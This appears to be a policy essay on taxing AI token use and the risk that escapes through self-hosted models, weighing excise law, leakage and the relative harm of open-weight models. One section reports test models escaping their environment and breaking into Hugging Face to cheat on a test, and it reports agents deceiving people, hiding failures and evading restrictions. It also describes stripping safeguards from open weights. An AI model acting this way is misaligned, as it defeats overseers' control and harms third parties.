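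Value-added tax (VAT) has a rule for businesses that supply themselves. A European hospital usually can't reclaim the VAT on what it buys, because medical care is exempt, so it can save tax by doing work in-house. EU law lets a member country charge VAT on such work at its open-market value. If the hospital processed tokens worth $1 million on its own cluster and the VAT rate was 20%, it would declare $200,000 in VAT. A car maker could reclaim the same charge immediately, so the rule matters mainly to organisations such as hospitals and banks.

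An excise can also apply to what a producer keeps. The US tax on spirits, generally $13.50 per gallon at 100 proof (50% alcohol), is due as soon as the spirit exists, even if the distiller never sells it. *Ream v. U.S. Department of the Treasury* (2026), a decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, explains that distillers must register their stills, put up a sign outside and give officials keys so they can inspect the premises day or night. A token tax on private clusters would be an excise of this kind, but inspectors would have to measure something less visible than whiskey.

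### Home brewing and home distilling

Congress treats home-made beer and whiskey in opposite ways. Americans have been free to brew beer and make wine at home since 1979, according to the *Amicus Brief* of the Center for Individual Rights, a law firm that supports home distillers. The tax code exempts up to 100 gallons of beer a year per adult, or 200 for a household with two or more adults. Home brewers need no federal permit and file no return.

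Distilling spirits at home is a felony, even for personal use, punishable by up to five years in prison. Congress banned it in 1868, a year after a House committee estimated that at least seven-eighths of all spirits escaped the tax. The government rarely enforces the ban. The dissenting judge in *Ream* noted that the latest conviction the plaintiff could cite was more than 50 years old. Amazon sells home stills that sellers openly advertise for making whiskey, according to Reason's *A Circuit Split Gives SCOTUS an Opportunity To Overturn a Federal Law* (2026).

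The Treasury has sometimes sent warning letters instead. Scott McNutt, a member of the Hobby Distillers Association, received one in 2014 because officials thought he might have bought a still. Hardware purchases would be almost useless as leads for a tax on home AI, because most people who buy a graphics card want it for games.

McNutt and other hobbyists sued, and in April 2026 two appeal courts reached opposite conclusions about the ban. In *McNutt v. US Department of Justice* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled that Congress could not use its taxing power to ban an activity merely because the product is hard to tax. The judges reasoned that a tax lets people do something if they pay, whereas this law stops taxable spirits from being made at all. They warned that the government's argument would also let Congress outlaw home businesses and remote work.

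Eleven days later the Sixth Circuit upheld the ban. It reasoned that home-made whiskey competes with taxed whiskey and that many home distillers would not pay the tax, so banning home stills moves drinkers to taxed spirits and raises revenue. A government could make the same leakage argument about self-hosting. But the judges relied on a history of evasion that they considered almost unique to alcohol, and a new token tax would have no such history. They also denied that their reasoning would let Congress tax bread and then ban home baking.

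The Supreme Court agreed on 19 October to hear the government's appeal in McNutt's case, and the hobbyists' brief is due on 13 January 2027, according to the docket for *Department of Justice v. McNutt* (2026). The question in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) is whether the ban on home distilling is "necessary and proper" for collecting taxes. If the hobbyists win, Congress could probably not ban home AI just to protect a token tax. It might still try to justify a ban under its power over interstate commerce, an argument the government dropped in McNutt's appeal.

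Neither court doubted that Congress can tax the spirits themselves, so a tax on tokens generated at home looks legally safer than a ban. Collecting it would still require checking what people do at home. The Sixth Circuit pointed out that John Ream, the brewer who brought that case, had not offered officials keys to his house. An inspector checking AI use would need access to a computer that may also hold the owner's letters, photographs and medical records.

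### Spain's "tax on the sun"

In October 2015 Spain adopted a decree that charged people for using electricity from their own solar panels. It applied only to installations connected to the grid, according to the IEA's *Royal Decree 900/2015 on self-consumption* (2017). Andersen's *Tax innovations introduced by Royal Decree Law 15/2018 on urgent measures* (2018) notes that this was legally a charge for access to the electricity network, not a tax. There is a case for such a charge, since a house with solar panels still needs the grid at night.

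Critics still called the charge the "sun tax". Spain's solar association saw the decree as a deliberate attempt to block self-generation, according to PV Tech's *Spanish government under fire after approving 'sun tax'* (2015). The law allowed reductions for some users with generating capacity of up to 10 kW, but a new government abolished the charge on 5 October 2018. Even Spain's Ministry for the Ecological Transition (2018) used the nickname when it announced the change.

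TaiyangNews' *Spain Approves Self-Consumption Of Power Decree* describes the rooftop solar market as close to nil for many years before the repeal and reports that the solar association expected 400 megawatts of new installations a year afterwards. The charge probably discouraged some people, but neither claim separates its effect from those of falling panel prices or other rules. Solar panels reduce pollution, so Spain was charging people for something that many of them thought the state should encourage. People who self-host AI to keep their data private or to save money might well feel the same way.

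Spain's ministry was to keep an administrative register of self-generation even after the country stopped charging for it, partly to run the electricity system and track renewable energy targets, according to Hogan Lovells' *RDL de medidas urgentes para la transicion energetica* (2018). A government could likewise ask owners of small private clusters to register without taxing them. That would at least improve on the current guesses about the untaxed share.

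### A reporting rule for private clusters

A firm with its own cluster is a much better candidate for self-reporting than a household because it already files tax returns and its servers are expensive enough to appear in its accounts. A workable rule could have five parts.

1. A size threshold. Firms above a certain amount of computing power must register. The total covers every site and affiliated company, so an owner can't avoid the tax by splitting a cluster between two buildings, as H.R. 10102's megawatt threshold seems to allow.
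2. An asset register. The firm lists its AI chips, where they are and when it bought, sold or scrapped them. Chip sellers report large sales to the tax office, which compares the two lists.
3. Server logs. Common programs for running models on a server can count input and output tokens. The firm keeps monthly totals for each machine and model, but not the prompts or answers, and multiplies the total by the tax rate.
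4. Audits. Officials compare the logs with records of how busy the chips were, and inspect some firms at random and others because the numbers look wrong.
5. A standard charge. If a firm has no reliable logs, officials assume full use all year, as they would for a missing meter reading.

According to a Fifth Circuit footnote, Congress considered a similar charge before banning home stills. The tax would have been on a distillery's capacity instead of its output, because that would be cheaper to collect and harder to evade. The table shows the annual tax on the eight-GPU server in the running example.

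| Records | Tokens per year | Tax at $0.02 per million | Tax at $2 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs show 20% utilisation | 63 billion | $1,260 | $126,000 |
| Logs show 60% utilisation | 189 billion | $3,780 | $378,000 |
| No reliable logs | 315 billion | $6,310 | $631,000 |

The assumed speed has to be high enough that firms don't save money by losing their logs. A firm running Qwen3-30B-A3B at the speeds Patil measured could owe several times the standard charge if it kept its logs. Officials could remove that incentive by basing the standard charge on the fastest model that firms commonly run on each chip.

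The threshold depends on the tax rate. Suppose officials audit one firm in five each year, an audit costs $800 as in the earlier example, and processing a return costs $40. The average cost is $200 per firm per year. At the lower rate, that is 16% of the $1,260 tax on one lightly used server but only 4% of the tax on four, so four servers, or 32 data-centre GPUs, might be a sensible threshold. At the corrective rate, the tax on a single GPU at 20% utilisation is about $15,800 a year, so the threshold could be one GPU. Either threshold should be based on computing power, whatever the type of chip. At the speeds in the running example, 25 gaming cards would equal one data-centre GPU.

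The ordinary profits tax would help enforce the lower rate. A US company that buys a $500,000 server can deduct the cost from its taxable profits, which saves it $105,000 at the federal rate of 21%. If it left the server out of its accounts to avoid the token tax, it would lose that deduction and save about $15,000 in token tax over four years. At the corrective rate it would save about $1.5 million, so hiding the server could leave the company better off. A nonprofit hospital would not face this deterrent at either rate, because it has no such deduction to lose. A company could also declare the server but claim that it runs only weather simulations, which an auditor would have to check against software records.

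Random audits would not deter a determined cheat. If auditors examine one firm in five and charge the unpaid tax plus a fine of the same amount, a firm that hides $100 of tax expects to pay only $40. Sellers' reports are therefore important, because auditors can use them to find firms that bought chips without declaring them. The reports would not cover servers bought abroad or second-hand unless the law also required owners to report resales.

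### Exempting personal devices

Home users would owe far less. The consumer graphics card in the running example produces about 79 million tokens a year, on which its owner would owe $1.58 at the lower rate. The state could add a line for this tax to the income tax return, with a table of standard amounts for each type of device. California used a similar table for its use tax in 2011, with amounts from $7 to $123 depending on income, according to Accounting Today's *More states expect taxpayers to report their use tax*.

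If a million people each owed $1.58 and about 10% reported it, the same share as Maine's taxpayers, the line would raise roughly $160,000. If 100 million filers each spent ten seconds reading it, they would spend about 278,000 hours in total. The lower rate is not worth collecting this way.

At the corrective rate, the average owner would owe $158 a year, and someone who ran agents day and night would owe about $3,150. But a careful hobbyist is more likely to declare the tax than a fraudster is, so it would discourage the hobbyist instead of the fraudster.

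Inspecting homes would cost more than it brought in. Suppose an inspection takes five hours and costs $200, and one home user in a hundred runs agents day and night. Inspecting 100 homes would cost $20,000 and uncover about $18,800 in tax, even if the inspectors found every token. Inspections might frighten other people into paying, but many people who have never broken the law would object to having their computers searched.

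A corrective tax should also be judged by the gain from stopping use that does more harm than good, rather than by its revenue, which only moves money from the user to the state. Suppose the tax persuades the average owner to give up half of their 79 million tokens, and the tokens given up were worth $1 per million to the owner but did $2 per million of harm. Society gains $1 per million, or about $39 a year, from an inspection that costs $200.

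It therefore makes sense to exempt personal use on consumer devices, much as Congress exempts home-brewed beer. The exemption should not cover people who sell access to a model from home, or firms that put gaming cards in a server room. The state could still collect a small levy on device purchases, which would require no inspections. If owners still gave up half their tokens, inspections would be worth their cost only if home use did about $6 of harm per million tokens, three times the assumed figure.

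## How dangerous untaxed use is compared with taxed use

The case for leaving home users alone assumed that self-hosted tokens do as much harm as API tokens, $2 per million. The relative risk, ρ, compares the two:

ρ = expected harm per untaxed token ÷ expected harm per taxed token

Expected harm is an average over everything people do with the tokens, including rare disasters. Nearly all tokens are used harmlessly on every route, so the average depends on a small minority of them. Suppose a successful break-in at a company takes 100 million tokens and does $1 million of damage. That is $10,000 per million tokens, so if one token in 5,000 goes to such break-ins, they add $2 per million tokens to the average harm.

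### Reasons to expect more or less harm

A company that sells API access can check its traffic for misuse and close the accounts responsible. In June 2025, OpenAI said it had banned ChatGPT accounts that Russian-speaking hackers were probably using to write malware, and others that it linked to two Chinese state hacking groups, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans ChatGPT Accounts Used by Russian, Iranian, and Chinese Hacker Groups* (2025). Nobody can do this for a model on a private server. Anyone with a model's weights can also remove the safeguards that make it refuse harmful requests, which RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) describes as cheap and within reach of many capable people. People with harmful aims therefore have good reasons to self-host, and they may make up a larger share of self-hosters than of API customers.

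But the protection on the taxed routes is far from complete. The Russian-speaking hackers used each temporary account for one conversation and then abandoned it, and they still distributed their malware, disguised as a tool for video games. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* mentions that some companies that host open-weight models promise not to keep their customers' data. Tokens from such a host are taxed, but the host may know little more about what its customers do than a company that rents out servers.

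Self-hosting might also do less harm, because the best models are closed and self-hosters have to use weaker ones. Hardware limits them too, at least at home. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gave each model up to 100 million tokens for a simulated attack on a company network. If an agent used all of them and read 15 tokens for each one it wrote, the home graphics card from the earlier examples would need more than a day just to write the output, and it could run only a small model.

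Hardware limits people much less when they can rent it. If several agents shared the eight-GPU server in the running example and kept it busy, it could process 100 million tokens in under three hours, for about $56 in rent. For $5,000, a criminal could pay for about 90 attempts. A hobbyist can't run a thousand capable agents at home, but someone with a modest budget could come fairly close by renting from a compute provider.

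People who self-host mostly do harmless things, such as drafting letters in a hospital or writing stories at home, but so do most API customers. Harmless self-hosted use lowers ρ only if harmless work makes up a larger share of self-hosted tokens than of API tokens. If one in 5,000 API tokens and one in 2,500 self-hosted tokens did the same kind of harm, almost all use of both would be harmless, but ρ would be 2.

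### How far open-weight models lag behind

Epoch AI measures general ability with an index that combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models. To estimate how far open-weight models lag behind the best models, its researchers took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, they found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better than that open-weight model. On average, that date was four months earlier.

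This method favors open models. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and said an open model had caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch AI required the open model's main score to be higher, the average lag grew to six months.

Even six months may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI points out that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively for public ones, and that closed developers sometimes hold back their best models. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn a four-month gap into one of nearly eight months. It also mentions that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosts,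 which may serve versions that perform worse than the originals.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) avoided this problem by downloading Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and running it on its own cloud servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model as equal in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. The tests give some support to the worry about public benchmarks. GLM-5.2 trailed Anthropic's Opus 4.8 by 12 points on a well-known public programming test (75% against 87%) and by 19 points on a private test that CAISI had written (42% against 61%). In *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), yaroslavvb used a different index and matched GLM-5.2 with a closed model only 3.4 months older.

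AISI tested models' hacking ability with 70 short tasks and the long simulated attack. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In the long attack, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse on the long attack than a closed model seven months older. In 2025 AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months, so the gap had narrowed.

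AISI warns that its tests cover only hacking and don't support conclusions about other abilities. It also does not claim that open models will repeat the large jump that two closed models made in April 2026. Later estimates of the lag in hacking ability for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August, differ. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives 6 to 7 months, while The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports an estimate of about four months from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body.

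| Ability | Open-weight model | Who measured it | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Best available, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| General | GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 6 months |
| General | GLM-5.2 | yaroslavvb | 3.4 months |
| Hacking, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | AISI | 4 months |
| Hacking, long attack | GLM-5.2 | AISI | Just under 7 months |
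| Hacking | GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 4 months |
| Hacking | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |
| Hacking | GLM-5.3 | NIST, reported by The Straits Times | About 4 months |
| General | Best that fits a consumer graphics card | Epoch AI (August 2025) | A year or less |

The last row matters most for home users, because the models in the other rows are generally too big for a home computer. A hobbyist's agent is therefore probably further behind the best closed models than those models are, though the estimate for consumer graphics cards is more than a year old.

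A lag protects people only from dangers that depend on the newest abilities, and simple fraud does not require them. For new hacking abilities, AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to find and fix weaknesses with the best closed models before attackers get something similar without safeguards. Defenders get a few months, but a hospital may need longer to replace an old computer system.

### Tests of dangerous abilities

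When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it also published *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, a study of the worst that someone might do with them. Researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on security puzzles. Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level for biology. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already public, because another open model scored about as well.

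That result is less reassuring now because it no longer describes the best open models. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, the larger gpt-oss model scored 140.8 and o3 scored 147.3, but Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 reached 151.6 in April 2026. Higher general ability doesn't necessarily mean greater skill in biology. RAND's researchers tested several open-weight models more recently and found their capabilities quite comparable to those of frontier models.

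CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested, but it did not check whether the answers were correct. RAND stresses that information is only a small part of what an attacker would need. They would still have to get the materials, make and test the biological agent, and release it. Someone using an API faces the same obstacles, so these reduce the expected harm on every route by about the same proportion and are no reason to think ρ is low.

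Hacking tests come closer to measuring a whole attack. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested the newer Kimi K3 on the same simulated company network, where an attacker has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. The network had no active defenders, and its designers had deliberately included a path for the attack, so these figures overstate what any of the models could do to a well-protected company.

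The comparison also makes closed models look more useful to criminals than they are. The institutes switched off some of the safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, but ordinary API customers get the version with safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attacks. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious requests, but it never refused when CAISI simply told it to develop an attack on a known flaw. An open model that succeeds one time in ten may be more useful to a criminal than a more capable model that refuses to continue partway through.

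Tests of GLM-5.3 give different estimates of how far it trails leading closed models. In tests by Irregular, a security research company, it completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. Leading closed models completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 in separate tests, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*, though the sets of attacks were not identical. Anthropic found a much smaller gap. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Anthropic's own Mythos model, The Straits Times reported. The results may differ because open models are nearly as good at a single step but lose track in a long operation. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, so an independent repeat of its test would help.

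GLM-5.3 may be less skilled than some of its scores suggest. When Irregular asked it to find flaws in open-source code, about 80% of the successful runs examined relied partly on code it had reconstructed from memory. Such recall would help it less with new software. But Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn recent Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Z.ai was worried enough to delay publishing the weights by two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

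### Where known misuse and accidents happened

Most of the well-documented cases of dangerous use involve closed models. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a large espionage campaign in which attackers used Claude to automate 80–90% of the work, according to the summary site *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. In September 2026, Anthropic revealed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", as quoted in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

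The best-known accident also involved closed models. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two of its models when they escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI said the models were looking for information to help them cheat in the test, according to Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did*. Another OpenAI research model got into a cryptocurrency wallet with a publicly known recovery phrase, Qazinform reported. Reuters found at least 20 studies and evaluations in which agents built on Chinese models deceived people, hid failures or tried to get round restrictions, but no evidence that any of the agents had escaped its operator's control.

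These accidents show that very capable agents can do damage when a developer runs them for its own purposes, but they provide little evidence about the risk from API customers. Nobody bought the tokens used to break into Hugging Face, so a tax on sales would not have covered them, although the token amount in H.R. 10044 might have. Most self-hosters have neither such capable models nor nearly as much hardware.

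The record of deliberate misuse is skewed toward hosted models because providers can see their own traffic. According to CBS News, Anthropic discovered the misuse of Claude partly because the model runs on a system the company oversees. Misuse of a model on a private server becomes known only if a victim or a security company works out from the attack which model the attacker used.

Differences in detection rates could greatly change the estimate of ρ. Suppose, for illustration, that investigators know of 50 cases of misuse through APIs and one through self-hosting, and that 10% of all tokens are self-hosted. If both kinds of misuse are equally likely to be detected, ρ is (1 ÷ 10) ÷ (50 ÷ 90), or about 0.2. Now suppose that providers detect one API case in 20, while outsiders detect only one self-hosted case in 1,000. There would then be 1,000 actual cases of each kind, and because self-hosting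 accounts for only a tenth of the tokens, ρ would be 9. The same known cases are therefore consistent with self-hosting being about a fifth as dangerous per token as API use, or nine times as dangerous.

There are a few documented cases of criminals using open models. According to Punto Informatico's *Agente AI con DeepSeek usato per colpire server vulnerabili*, the security company Palo Alto Networks found that a Chinese criminal had connected DeepSeek's model to a free agent program and set it to look for vulnerable servers. The agent found 84 servers running one product, picked a target and tried a published attack. When that failed, it switched to another product and failed again. The researchers were still impressed, because the agent did in minutes what normally takes many hours.

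It is unclear whether this criminal ran DeepSeek privately or paid for an API, so the case may not involve untaxed use. The same is true of the DeepSeek attacks that CrowdStrike reported. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) cites a security consultant who said that users of Russian-language hacking forums have discussed how easily they can get GLM-5.2 to help them. This shows interest among criminals but not how many of them used the model.

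Self-hosting can also prevent harm. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the break-in with leading closed models, the models' safeguards blocked several requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and contained the attack quickly. Clem Delangue, the company's chief executive, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI, an AI safety organisation, considers this overstated, and argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

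The overall gain to defenders is unknown. ρ compares only harms, so defensive benefits do not lower it. But a government that taxed self-hosting should take into account that the tax would also discourage some defensive use.

### A range for the relative risk

For deliberate misuse, ρ is the product of two factors:

ρ = m × q

Here m is the harmful share of untaxed tokens divided by the harmful share of taxed tokens, and q is the damage each harmful untaxed token does relative to a harmful taxed one. If harmful use is three times as common among self-hosted tokens as among taxed ones, but each harmful self-hosted token does half as much damage, ρ is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5.

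There are no data for calculating m. State hackers used ChatGPT and Claude even though they risked losing their accounts, so convenience and better models may keep many criminals on APIs. In that case, m could be close to 1. But the advantages of secrecy could push it well above 1. The table uses values from 1 to 5, though the evidence doesn't rule out 10.

The tests allow a rough estimate of q. An older model can write a fraudulent email about as well as a new one, so q is roughly 1 for simple fraud. For advanced hacking, q is probably about 0.15, because Kimi K3 succeeded one time in ten and the best closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten. If the safeguards on closed models stop most criminal attempts, q could rise to 1. For biology, q could exceed 1, because a weaker model that answers a dangerous question does more damage than a closed model that refuses it.

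Accidents need a separate estimate because nobody intends them. Self-hosters run fewer and weaker agents, which suggests a low ρ. But no provider is there to notice when an agent goes wrong, and Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored explicit instructions. A range of 0.1 to 2 for ρ seems reasonable.

| Type of harm | m | q | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and other crimes that older models can assist | 1 to 5 | 1 | 1 to 5 |
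| Advanced hacking | 1 to 5 | 0.15 to 1 | 0.15 to 5 |
| Help with biological weapons | 1 to 5 | 0.2 to 2 | 0.2 to 10 |
| Accidents with autonomous agents | – | – | 0.1 to 2 |

These ranges are judgements based on very weak evidence. Only the hacking row rests on direct tests of what the models can do, and even there the range depends on a guess about how well safeguards work. The biology row is the least certain, because there has been no such attack to learn from and the tests measure answers to questions rather than completed weapons.

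Averaging the rows, with each weighted by its share of the harm from taxed use, gives a single ρ for all harm. If fraud accounts for 40% of that harm, advanced hacking for 30%, biological weapons for 10% and accidents for 20%, the low ends of the ranges give an overall ρ of about 0.5 and the high ends about 5. If biological weapons instead account for half of the expected harm, and the other shares shrink in proportion, the range is about 0.4 to 7.

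A tax on APIs would also change ρ. Suppose ρ is 3 before the tax, and the tax leads ordinary companies to move routine work onto their own servers, doubling the number of self-hosted tokens. If the new tokens are as harmful as the average API token, ρ falls to 2. The original self-hosters would be as dangerous as before, and the companies' tokens would now also go untaxed.

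## Calculating how much risk escapes

If ρ is 2, each self-hosted token does twice as much expected harm as an API token, but self-hosters also process far fewer tokens. The escaped risk share, E, takes account of both. Suppose people process N tokens in total and each taxed token does expected harm r. The taxed tokens then do (1 − s) × N × r of harm and the untaxed tokens do s × N × ρ × r. Dividing the untaxed harm by the total gives

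E = ρs ÷ (1 − s + ρs)

| Untaxed share of tokens | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 2 | ρ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| s = 10% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 36% |
| s = 25% | 6% | 14% | 25% | 40% | 63% |
| s = 30% | 8% | 18% | 30% | 46% | 68% |

With the earlier ranges of 1% to 25% for s and about 0.5 to 5 for ρ, E could be anywhere from 0.5% to 63%. A government could reasonably ignore a gap of 0.5% but not one of 63%. Most of the uncertainty comes from s, because the ratio of untaxed to taxed harm is ρ × s ÷ (1 − s), and over these ranges s ÷ (1 − s) varies 33-fold while ρ varies tenfold. A register of private clusters might therefore narrow the estimate more than further tests of what open-weight models can do.

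E also depends on which harm the tax is meant to reduce. At s = 10%, the range for E is 1% to 18% for accidents with autonomous agents, because ρ for accidents is probably between 0.1 and 2. For help with biological weapons, the range is 2% to 53%. A tax like Slesinsky's, aimed at people who leave agents running, would probably miss a smaller share of the risk it targets than a tax aimed at deliberate misuse.

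### When users move into the gap

E describes harm at one moment, before anyone responds to the tax. If the tax reduces API use by D tokens and λD of them move to untaxed routes, the harm on taxed routes falls by D × r and the harm on untaxed routes rises by λD × ρr. The total changes by

−D × r × (1 − λρ)

In the earlier example, API use falls by 20 billion tokens a day and 5 billion of those move to self-hosted machines, so λ is 25%. At $2 of harm per million tokens, API harm falls by $40,000 a day. If ρ is 2, self-hosted harm rises by $20,000 a day, so the tax prevents half the harm it appears to prevent. If ρ is 5, self-hosted harm rises by $50,000 a day, so the tax increases total harm by $10,000 a day.

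A tax backfires in this way whenever λ, the share of lost use that moves, is greater than 1/ρ. The threshold is 50% for a ρ of 2 and 20% for a ρ of 5. If ρ is 1 or less, moving users can't raise total harm, because λ can't exceed 100%.

Soda taxes show that leakage can reach such levels when the alternative is easy. Seiler, Tuchman and Yao (2020), in *The Impact of Soda Taxes*, found that Philadelphia's tax cut sales of taxed drinks in the city by 46%, but that shopping outside the city reduced the net fall to 22%. That implies a λ of about 52%. Soda is equally harmful wherever it is bought, so ρ was 1 and the tax still reduced the total harm. If the soda bought outside the city had been twice as harmful, the tax would have slightly increased the total harm.

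Here ρ compares the tokens that move with all the tokens that leave the API, so it is not quite the ρ in the formula for E. The tokens that leave can differ a great deal from the average. *Should We Tax Sugar-Sweetened Beverages?* (Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky, 2019) makes the same point about soda. The benefit of a tax depends on the harm done by the people who respond to it, and nobody knows whether heavy users with costly health problems respond more or less than others.

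For AI the difference could be decisive. Suppose 1,000 million tokens leave the API, of which 990 million come from ordinary users who do no harm and 10 million from criminals. A tenth of the ordinary tokens move to self-hosting and the rest disappear, while the criminals move all of theirs. Only 109 million tokens have moved, so λ is about 11%, but all of the harm has moved with them and the tax has not reduced it. The tokens that moved are on average about nine times as harmful as all the tokens that left, so ρ is about 9 and λρ equals 1.

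λ leaves out extra use on self-hosted servers, which adds to the risk that escapes. If each token that moves leads the owner to run one more overnight, a λ of 20% has the same effect as a λ of 40% with no extra use.

Leakage can also be negative. *Negative Leakage* (Fullerton, Karney and Baylis, 2011) describes a carbon tax that leads the taxed industry to replace fuel with machinery, which draws capital away from the untaxed industry and shrinks it. The AI equivalent would be a tax that rewarded API companies for running safety checks on every conversation. The checks need chips, so server rents would rise and some people might stop self-hosting. A plain tax on tokens gives companies no such reward, so this effect is unlikely to reduce leakage under the proposals made so far.

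### The best rate when only APIs pay

Leakage also changes how high the tax should be. Suppose a government raises a tax that already stands at t per token by a tiny amount, and one more token leaves the API. Its user was almost indifferent between staying and leaving, so leaving costs them almost nothing. The state loses t in revenue. Other people gain r because the API token no longer does harm, but lose λρr on average because some of the use continues elsewhere. The government should keep raising the tax until the loss equals the gain:

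t* = r × (1 − λρ)

With ρ = 2 and λ = 0.2, the best rate is 60% of r. A government that estimated the harm at $2 per million tokens would charge $1.20. The server in the running example would then have to be 25% busy to compete with the taxed API, compared with 19% under the full $2 tax.

| Leakage rate | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 2 | ρ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 10% | 95% of r | 90% | 80% | 50% |
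| λ = 20% | 90% of r | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| λ = 50% | 75% of r | 50% | 0% | Negative |

Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues (2018) set out a general condition for corrective taxes in *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies*. It gives the same formula if the tax on self-hosted tokens has to be zero. They assume that harm per unit is fixed, that the state returns the revenue to the public and that markets are perfectly competitive. The last assumption is doubtful for closed models. If a developer already charges $2 per million tokens more than its costs, that markup discourages use as much as a $2 tax would, and there may be no case for adding another $1.20.

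Charging the full r despite leakage can be worse than having no tax. Some users leave as soon as the tax reaches one cent and others only when it reaches $2, so if demand falls steadily with price, those who leave give up about $1 of value per million tokens on average. If λρ is 0.6, their leaving prevents only $0.80 of harm per million tokens, so total harm falls by less than the value they give up. This happens whenever λρ is above one half, well below the level at which the tax would raise total harm.

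Economists have reached similar formulas for other taxes. Kay (2025), in *Pollution Taxes and Clean Subsidies in an Open Economy*, finds that a country that can use only a pollution tax should set it at the harm multiplied by one minus the leakage rate. Kay measures leakage in pollution instead of output, so the rate corresponds to λρ and can exceed one if foreign producers are much dirtier. *Carbon Leakage under Incomplete Environmental Regulation* gives illustrative leakage estimates of 25–30% or higher for steelmakers in the EU's emissions trading scheme. Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2019), in *Regressive Sin Taxes, With an Application to the Optimal Soda Tax*, calculate that the best soda tax rate for a single city could be as much as 60% below the best national rate because people can shop across the city's border.

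A negative rate in the table means that the government should subsidise API use to draw people away from self-hosting. Green and Sheshinski (1976), in *Direct Versus Indirect Remedies for Externalities*, studied such indirect remedies, which reduce a harm by taxing or subsidising goods related to the one that causes it. Subsidising API access reduces self-hosted harm because API access is a substitute for self-hosting. Taxing chips and rented servers has the same effect because they are complements, which people need in order to self-host. Green and Sheshinski showed that the best policy sometimes consists only of indirect remedies, even when the government could tax the harmful good itself.

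In Kay's model, if the government can subsidise clean production as well as tax dirty production, the best tax and subsidy add up to the full harm, and higher leakage shifts the balance towards the subsidy. Suppose leakage is 40% and a further 20% of the lost production moves to clean producers at home. Kay's formulas then split the $2 of harm into a $1 tax and a $1 subsidy. For AI, the closest thing to clean production might be an API that checks every conversation for misuse. But buyers in Kay's model can't tell clean output from dirty, whereas a fraudster would notice the checks, and so would a hospital that self-hosts to keep its records private.

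Another option is to limit the average harm per token instead of taxing each token. Holland (2012), in *Emissions taxes versus intensity standards*, shows that a limit on emissions per unit of output can beat the best emissions tax when there is leakage. A company can meet the limit by selling more clean output, so the rule works partly as a subsidy and keeps prices low. An API company under such a limit would want more harmless customers and have no reason to drive them to their own servers. The regulator would have to measure the harm from each company's tokens, which is much harder than reading its sales figures.

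### Measuring an imperfect tax with R-squared

Besides the gap, a flat tax on tokens has another flaw, because it charges the same for tokens used to write a birthday message as for tokens used in a break-in. Jacobsen and colleagues worked out how to measure the loss from such errors with R-squared, a standard statistic. A regression fits a line that predicts one quantity from others, and R-squared is the share of the variation in that quantity that the line accounts for. Under certain conditions, the R-squared from predicting true harm with the information the tax is based on equals the share of the possible gain that the tax captures.

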